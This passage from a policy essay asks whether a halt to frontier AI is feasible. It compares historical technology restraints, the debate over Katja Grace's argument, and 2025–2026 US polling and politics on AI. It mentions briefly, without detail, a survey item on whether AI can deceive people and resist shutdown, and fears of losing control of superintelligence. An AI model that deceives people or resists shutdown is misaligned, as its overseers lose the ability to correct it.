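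Commercial interest was already growing during the pause. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, on behalf of two scientists who had signed the letter. One of them co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a gene carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the breach, and that the university investigated only when rumours spread.

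In 2004, Berg doubted that another conference like Asilomar would work where economic self-interest was strong and people had already taken sides. Both conditions seem to apply to AI in 2026, which looks much more like gene cloning in 1977 than in 1974, when scientists called for a pause on some experiments.

### Human cloning and edited babies

After Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for research on human cloning, and governments around the world took similar steps. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that the magazine Wired predicted that a "rogue lab", or perhaps China, would clone a human anyway. Thirty years after Dolly, nobody has publicly shown a cloned baby, which Sandberg attributes to very little demand for one.

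Research on embryonic stem cells, by contrast, carried on after Congress cut off most federal money for it in 1996, because private funders and American states paid instead. Withdrawing public money does little to stop research that others are eager to fund.

Scientists also called for a voluntary ban on heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. Some of them had led the 1974 appeal, as *Trust in Science* notes. Ethics committees, funders and clinics were supposed to uphold the ban, but they had no good way to detect secret work. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

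The ban therefore failed to prevent the first violation but remained in place afterward. That was possible because the experiment affected only a few children, however seriously. If Scher and colleagues are right that humanity could not recover from losing control of a superintelligence, a halt to AI would have to prevent even the first violation.

### Biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The convention now has 188 members, but it has no inspectors. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that there has been no documented biological attack by one state on another since then.

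The Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty, secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Russia admitted to it in 1992.

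So the treaty looks successful judged by whether states used the weapons, but much less so judged by whether they developed them. A halt to AI would have to prevent development, though a frontier data centre is much easier to find than a laboratory that grows bacteria. Sandberg also notes that chemical weapons, which do have a treaty organisation to enforce their ban, are much rarer than they could be, though some states have still used them.

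### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985, researchers reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole. At first they promised only to halve their use of CFCs. As the evidence grew stronger, they agreed to end almost all production, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones, which received money to help them switch.

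Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Governments report what they make and trade, but scientists can also check for emissions by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. The ozone layer thins and recovers slowly, so a few years of cheating did limited damage, but a secret advance in AI might leave other countries only months to respond.

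Manufacturers could also make substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted early limits on CFCs but announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Under the treaty, hundreds of millions of people could keep the refrigerators they owned, and the new ones they eventually bought kept food just as cold.

### Nuclear power and the rising standard

The United States never banned nuclear power, but developers began almost no new reactors there between the late 1970s and 2013. From about 1970, regulators made safety rules steadily stricter, often under public pressure. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that this raised construction costs tenfold. Compliance was easy to check because every plant needs a licence and nobody can build one secretly. Elsewhere, France kept building reactors, and China has built dozens. The American slowdown has eased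 recently as politicians look for low-carbon electricity.

This halt is the closest of the five to a demand for absolute reliability, and it suggests three ways such a demand can become a ban.

First, the standard may have no end point. American rules require nuclear plants to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", and someone could nearly always argue that one more precaution is reasonable.

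Second, AI Impacts observes that regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well and little blame for refusing something useful. They therefore have good reason to ask for another precaution.

Third, an industry that builds less also learns less. A new technology often gets cheaper by a constant fraction, r, each time its total output doubles. After n doublings, a unit that first cost C₀ costs

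C₀ × (1 − r)ⁿ

If each doubling of total construction lowers the cost of a plant by 20%, three doublings cut it to about 51% of its starting level. If regulation prevents those doublings, the industry pays nearly twice as much per plant, so it builds fewer and learns still less. AI Impacts thinks American engineers also learned more slowly how to build plants safely. A strict standard can therefore delay the evidence and experience needed to meet it.

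AI Impacts estimates that restrictions on nuclear power have sometimes led to tens of billions of dollars in losses and thousands of deaths a year in a single country. The estimate comes from an author who considers public support for the current safety rules "gravely mistaken". Cheap coal and gas, high interest rates and weaker growth in electricity demand than utilities had expected also contributed to the slowdown. China, where reactors face fewer obstacles, still gets only about 5% of its electricity from them.

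A regulator could halt frontier AI in the same way, by asking for ever more tests without saying how many would be enough. A demanding standard can still be justified. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that a company whose mistake might kill everyone should have to present a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear plants and airliners. (He works at Anthropic but writes for himself.) No developer can yet make such a case for a system that powerful, so his rule would stop development at that point until one could. Unlike the nuclear rules, it could state in advance what evidence would be enough.

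### How AI compares

Sandberg concludes from a longer list of cases that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when a single authority can decide on a ban and enforce it. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply out of sight and have strong reasons to do so. Substitutes for the technology and agreement about its harm also seem to have helped in some of the five cases.

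| | Few actors | Visible activity | Substitutes | Little profit forgone | Agreement on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly | Other experiments | Yes, at first | No |
| Cloning and edited babies | No | No | Other fertility treatments | Yes | Mostly |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Other weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes, as producers | Yes | Yes | Fairly little | Yes, increasingly |
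| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Coal and gas | For most companies | No |
| Frontier AI | Yes, for now | Partly | Only for some uses | No | No |

Of the conditions that helped earlier halts, AI comes closest to meeting the one that few actors be involved. Carlsmith considers the concentrated chip supply an important source of leverage, though that leverage will weaken as training gets cheaper.

AI development is only partly visible to outsiders, who can see a large data centre more easily than they can tell what it is doing. They would have no trouble telling what a nuclear power station is doing.

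Whether AI has substitutes depends on what a halt covers. If it covered only the training of new models, existing ones could keep doing their current jobs. But nothing else offers what developers hope the next models will provide, such as automated research. The equivalent of the new refrigerator would be a reliably controllable AI with the same abilities, and nobody knows how to build one.

There is little agreement among AI researchers or among governments about the harm AI could cause. The recombinant DNA pause happened despite disagreement, but it was a request to a small group of scientists to wait a few months.

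The clearest difference between these cases and AI is money. In all five cases, the people who stopped had a substitute or gave up fairly little. Nobody was selling products made with recombinant DNA in 1974, whereas AI companies already have paying customers and enormous investments to recover. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power, where much of the benefit would have been cleaner air for everyone.

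AI also has around a billion users, far more than gene cloning or nuclear engineering ever had. The ozone treaty shows that restrictions can succeed even when a technology has many users, because refrigerator owners barely noticed the change. A limit only on training new models would disturb AI users about as little at first.

### Katja Grace and her critics

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, made the best-known argument that restraint in developing technology is common. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and many kinds of medical research. She writes that American regulators prohibited human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

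Grace adds that small obstacles can hold up a valuable invention. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She infers that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than most people think. She also argues that an AI likely to destroy its makers has no value to them, so they would build it only by mistake, and better information could stop them.

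Critics reply that the technologies people gave up offered little economic or military advantage. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, makes this case in an essay that Drago quotes in *Technocalvinism*. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, gas and hydroelectricity. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Mechanize concludes that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if the technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

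Drago calls this claim unfalsifiable because whenever people give up a technology, Mechanize can say afterwards that its advantages were not overwhelming. He also thinks the company has a motive to make the claim, since it is recruiting engineers who might otherwise feel responsible for what they build.

The claim can be tested if one judges a technology's advantages before learning what happened to it. Nuclear weapons seemed decisive from the start, yet most of the about thirty countries that explored building them gave up. This only partly refutes the claim, because many of those countries had a substitute, an American or Soviet promise to protect them.

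Geoengineering would cool the planet by methods such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet no country has deployed it, and opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most research. But no company could collect those benefits, and AI Impacts concedes that uncertainty about who would capture the value is the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

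The critics have the stronger argument on this point, because none of Grace's examples offered a single company as much as advanced AI seems to offer its developers. However, Mechanize accepts that "delaying or regulating" the use of a transformative technology may be possible. Its argument is therefore a serious objection to a permanent ban but a much weaker one to a pause of a few years. Mechanize also assumes that developers will control what they build, which contradicts Grace's second argument.

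### Which cases people count

Lists of restrained technologies can make restraint look easier than it is. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which concerns about harm overcame a strong incentive, so every case it includes is a success for restraint. If people tried to halt 1,000 technologies and succeeded with 20, a list of those 20 would look impressive despite the 2% success rate. Restraint can also look rarer than it is, because weapons that were built, such as the atomic bomb, are well known, while weapons and machines that governments quietly decided not to build leave little trace.

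A fairer sample of attempts to halt technologies would include more failures. Decades of laws against recreational drugs have not stopped people from making them, and chemists have invented new drugs to get around the rules. Prosecutions have not eliminated file sharing either.

The failure most relevant to AI is probably the US government's attempt in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls. Sandberg blames the failure on how easily people could copy code and on the growth of global trade over the internet. *Restricting dangerous research* adds that online shopping needed encryption and that American companies were becoming less competitive because they had to sell weakened software abroad.

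An open-weight AI model, like encryption software, is a file that anyone can copy, so the history of encryption is a better guide to recalling published models. The chips that train frontier models are more like the materials and equipment for making nuclear weapons, which Sandberg says governments have restricted even though they could not keep the underlying science secret. The history of nuclear materials is therefore a better guide to preventing the training of new models.

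## Whether public concern can sustain a strict standard

American regulators kept tightening the rules for nuclear power partly because the public wanted them to. The public gave up little, because coal and gas still supplied electricity. A halt to AI would need voters' support for years, without a comparable substitute. Most Americans say that AI worries them and is moving too fast, but far fewer choose a halt when pollsters also offer a slowdown.

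### How many people want a halt

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a widely cited survey of 2,000 American adults from the autumn of 2025. In it, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

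The 64% combines two opinions. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said never and 34% said only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The first group would presumably object even if somebody proved it safe, so only about a third of the sample chose "prohibit until proven safe".

The survey also asked about each policy separately, and people approved of several that are hard to combine. An immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe had 64% support, and slow, heavily regulated development had 73%. The full results in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) show that regulating AI "like software" was also more popular than the pause.

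In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Stopping work on powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated" drew 30%, and slowing down drew 47%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that month that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Even the 30% who chose stopping were not asking for proof of safety, since a developer could evaluate its model's safety through ordinary testing.

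At the other extreme, *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, asked people whether they agreed with a statement and gave them no alternative policy.

| Poll | What respondents did | Share in favour of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Agreed or disagreed that companies should hold off on AI smarter than humans until they have shown that people can control it | 82% |
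| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Gave their position after reading a description of superhuman AI | 64%, including 30% who said never |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Picked one of four options, including a slowdown | 30% |

The polls differ in date, sample and the kind of AI they describe, so wording doesn't explain the whole gap. But people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, and many who would accept a ban would probably prefer a slowdown.

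General attitudes toward AI are much less sensitive to wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026 that recruited people at random, and all five found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle option. Quinnipiac's March poll found that 55% expected more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew's random sample put the figure at 3%.

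Opinions about speed are also fairly consistent. In a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC on 24–28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found 63% saying "too quickly" and 19% saying "about right", though 16% were not sure.

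People who want AI to slow down don't all fear the same thing. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% more about AI agents acting on their own. Proof that a system stays under its owner's control would reassure the second group but not the first. It also would not help a Minnesota truck driver interviewed in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), whose main concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks.

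### What people would give up

Some pollsters mention a drawback in their questions, usually delay. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Asked to choose, 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% did the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). But most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so they would hardly see a slowdown as a drawback.

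The prospect of losing to China is a more serious test of public concern. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In April 2026 the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters directly about the trade-off. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. In the company's earlier polling, most voters also wanted to keep that lead.

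These answers are encouraging for people who want strict rules, but a halt would give up more of the lead than strict rules would. Many respondents may also think the United States has no lead to lose. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% believed China was ahead in AI, while 12% believed the United States was. Opinion might shift if a president told voters every day that a halt was giving up an American lead. In the same survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, a view held by 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats.

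None of these questions asks respondents to give up money, and a question about data centres suggests how much that can matter. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. If a $5 cost reduced support for a halt in the same proportion, the Future of Life Institute's 64% would become

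64% × 23/37 ≈ 40%

This is only an illustration, since people may care more about human survival than about a local building. A halt could also deprive them of something harder to price than electricity. In the institute's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts. Respondents might answer very differently if they were told that a halt would delay cancer treatments by several years than if they were asked only about safety.

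### Using AI while fearing it

More than a billion people use AI, and Americans are using it more even as their opinion of it worsens. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, while the share expecting it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four used chatbots every day, though more expected AI to harm society than to help it.

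Heavy use of AI suggests that voters would resist a standard strict enough to take away the models they already have, but it doesn't prove that their worry is insincere. People who drive to work can still support speed limits. Giving up a chatbot would deprive someone of a useful tool without making the next model safer, and the chatbot probably isn't what they fear.

The pattern holds between countries too. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". But *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia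 and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

People who like AI may still want rules for it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found the strongest support for regulation in China, Britain and the United States, and the weakest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. A Chinese government that agreed to restrain its companies might therefore face little public resistance. But agreeing that AI "requires regulation" is a much weaker position than wanting its development to stop.

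### The November 2026 midterms

Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't affect votes. AI became a prominent issue in the 2026 midterms, according to an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres.

Even so, Transformer concluded after the election that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. These results are weak evidence of what voters wanted, because Democrats won by wide margins and many of the winners would have won without the groups' help. The results may still matter in Congress, where members now have less reason to fear the industry's money. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more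 likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

The local exceptions are unsurprising because a data centre is a visible target and people worry about its effect on their bills. In the Politico poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. Anger about bills could help pass a limit on data centres, which would also limit computing power. But that support might disappear if the companies paid for their own power stations, even if their models were still unsafe.

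Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A Fox News poll early in the year found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Americans trust the companies even less, and Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. This distrust is a problem for any standard that relies on somebody to certify AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, international scientific organisations were the most popular choice to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, but no such organisation has the power to do so.

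### Public awareness as a strategy

Some campaigners put public awareness first because they doubt that governments will restrain AI without pressure. Their strategy relies on a chain of events:

1. People learn what developers are building and what has already gone wrong.
2. They conclude that the danger is serious.
3. The issue becomes salient, meaning important enough to affect how they vote.
4. Politicians respond by passing laws.

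The model by Roussel and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to try this, because a state's choice in the model depends on how bad the state *believes* a loss of control would be. But they acknowledge that rising concern doesn't necessarily become policy.

Campaigners sometimes go straight to politicians. In August 2025, PauseAI's British branch released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges. Such a campaign needs only a few dozen people to care a great deal, not the millions that protests and petitions are meant to reach.

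Some evidence links information to concern. The Future of Life Institute tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But the test asked whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so anyone who already thought AI was dangerous was likely to score better. People who described themselves as experts, or who used AI every day, were more open to unrestricted development. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that more knowledgeable people were more supportive of regulation, but neither survey can show that learning about AI changed anyone's mind.

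The third step is the weakest. Suppose 64% of voters want a halt, and 3% of those would switch their vote over it. That is

0.64 × 0.03 ≈ 1.9%

of the electorate. If 16% want development to continue, and 12% of those would switch, they also make up

0.16 × 0.12 ≈ 1.9%

A minority a quarter the size of the majority has as much electoral influence if its members are four times as likely to vote on the issue. Investors and employees of AI companies have obvious reasons to care that much. Campaigners for a halt therefore gain more by making existing supporters care more than by raising support from 64% to 70%.

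The laws that result may also be milder than campaigners want. In September, Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, called for the country to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place" (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). That condition is much easier to meet than proof of safety. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between policies, mandatory safety standards won every time they were an option, which suggests that the public would settle for partial regulation.

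Public awareness could also restrain companies without a law, through pressure from customers, employees or investors. Customers have applied little pressure, since use of AI has grown along with distrust. Employees have more influence because the leading companies depend on a few thousand technical staff, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter showed that many of them are worried. But a company that slows down to please its staff can speed up again when a rival pulls ahead, as Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause suggests. Public pressure is therefore a poor substitute for a binding limit, though it can help bring one about.

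### Whether incidents change minds

Campaigners often expect a serious accident to persuade the public where argument has not. The Hugging Face incident is a partial test of this, and general opinion hardly moved. The share of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI in their daily lives was 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September. The 11-point rise came before March, and so before most of the year's dramatic incidents. The AP-NORC and Pew figures on speed, taken before and after July, are also nearly identical.

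Fear of extinction relates more closely to the incident, and it has risen since last year. In YouGov polls, 43% of Americans in 2023 and 37% in March 2025 were concerned that AI could end the human race. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The incident may have contributed to the rise, but Amodei and other company leaders also issued warnings that month, and these polls cannot separate the two effects.

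The earlier figures suggest that alarm can fade. The open letter and the extinction statement of 2023 were widely publicized, but two years later concern was six points lower. That decline is small, and it is too early to know whether the 2026 increase will last longer.

The political split may matter more. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more worried about extinction than liberals (45% to 42%). Liberals' concern has since risen by 19 points, while conservatives' has not changed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If concern about AI becomes a mark of party loyalty, as concern about climate change did, more alarm could make a lasting law harder to pass. So far, milder measures have support in both parties. The AI Policy Institute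 found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

### Objections to relying on public opinion

The public doesn't need to estimate the risk from AI to have a view on how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can estimate that a dam has a one in 10,000 chance of failing each year, but they have no special authority to decide that the people living below it should accept that chance. Critics can argue that the public is a poor judge of technical risk. Elon University's *Poll*, from July 2025, found the public considerably more negative than experts about AI's effects on curiosity, creativity and decision-making, and more likely to say they didn't know. But those questions weren't about losing control of AI, on which experts disagree widely.

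A second worry is that frightened legislators write bad laws. The broad list of forbidden traits in the Sanders–Casar bill shows how this could happen. But alarm can also help produce a better law, as it did with drug regulation. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and much of the drafting was done before the deaths made it urgent. The law it passed in 1938 required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

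The drug law also stayed in force after public alarm faded. Once Congress passes a strict standard, its opponents need both houses and usually the president to repeal it, so the obstacles that now make a ban hard to pass would later make it hard to undo. Public concern might have to be intense for only a year or two. A strict standard is most likely to last when companies can meet it. Drug makers could test a solvent on animals and keep selling medicine, but a frontier developer required to prove its model safe would have nothing new to sell until it could, and would lobby for repeal every year.

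Public consent matters ethically as well as politically. Developers who believe their work has a 10% chance of killing everyone are imposing that risk on people who never agreed to it. Those people have a claim to be asked even if their fears are exaggerated, which is one reason to make strong public support a condition for lifting a ban. But a poll is a poor form of consent when most respondents have only just read a description of what they are judging. A government that invoked consent to stop AI would also have to allow it if voters changed their minds after seeing what a halt made them give up. And a worldwide halt would affect many countries where most people with strong feelings about AI like it, and where almost nobody has asked the public about a halt.
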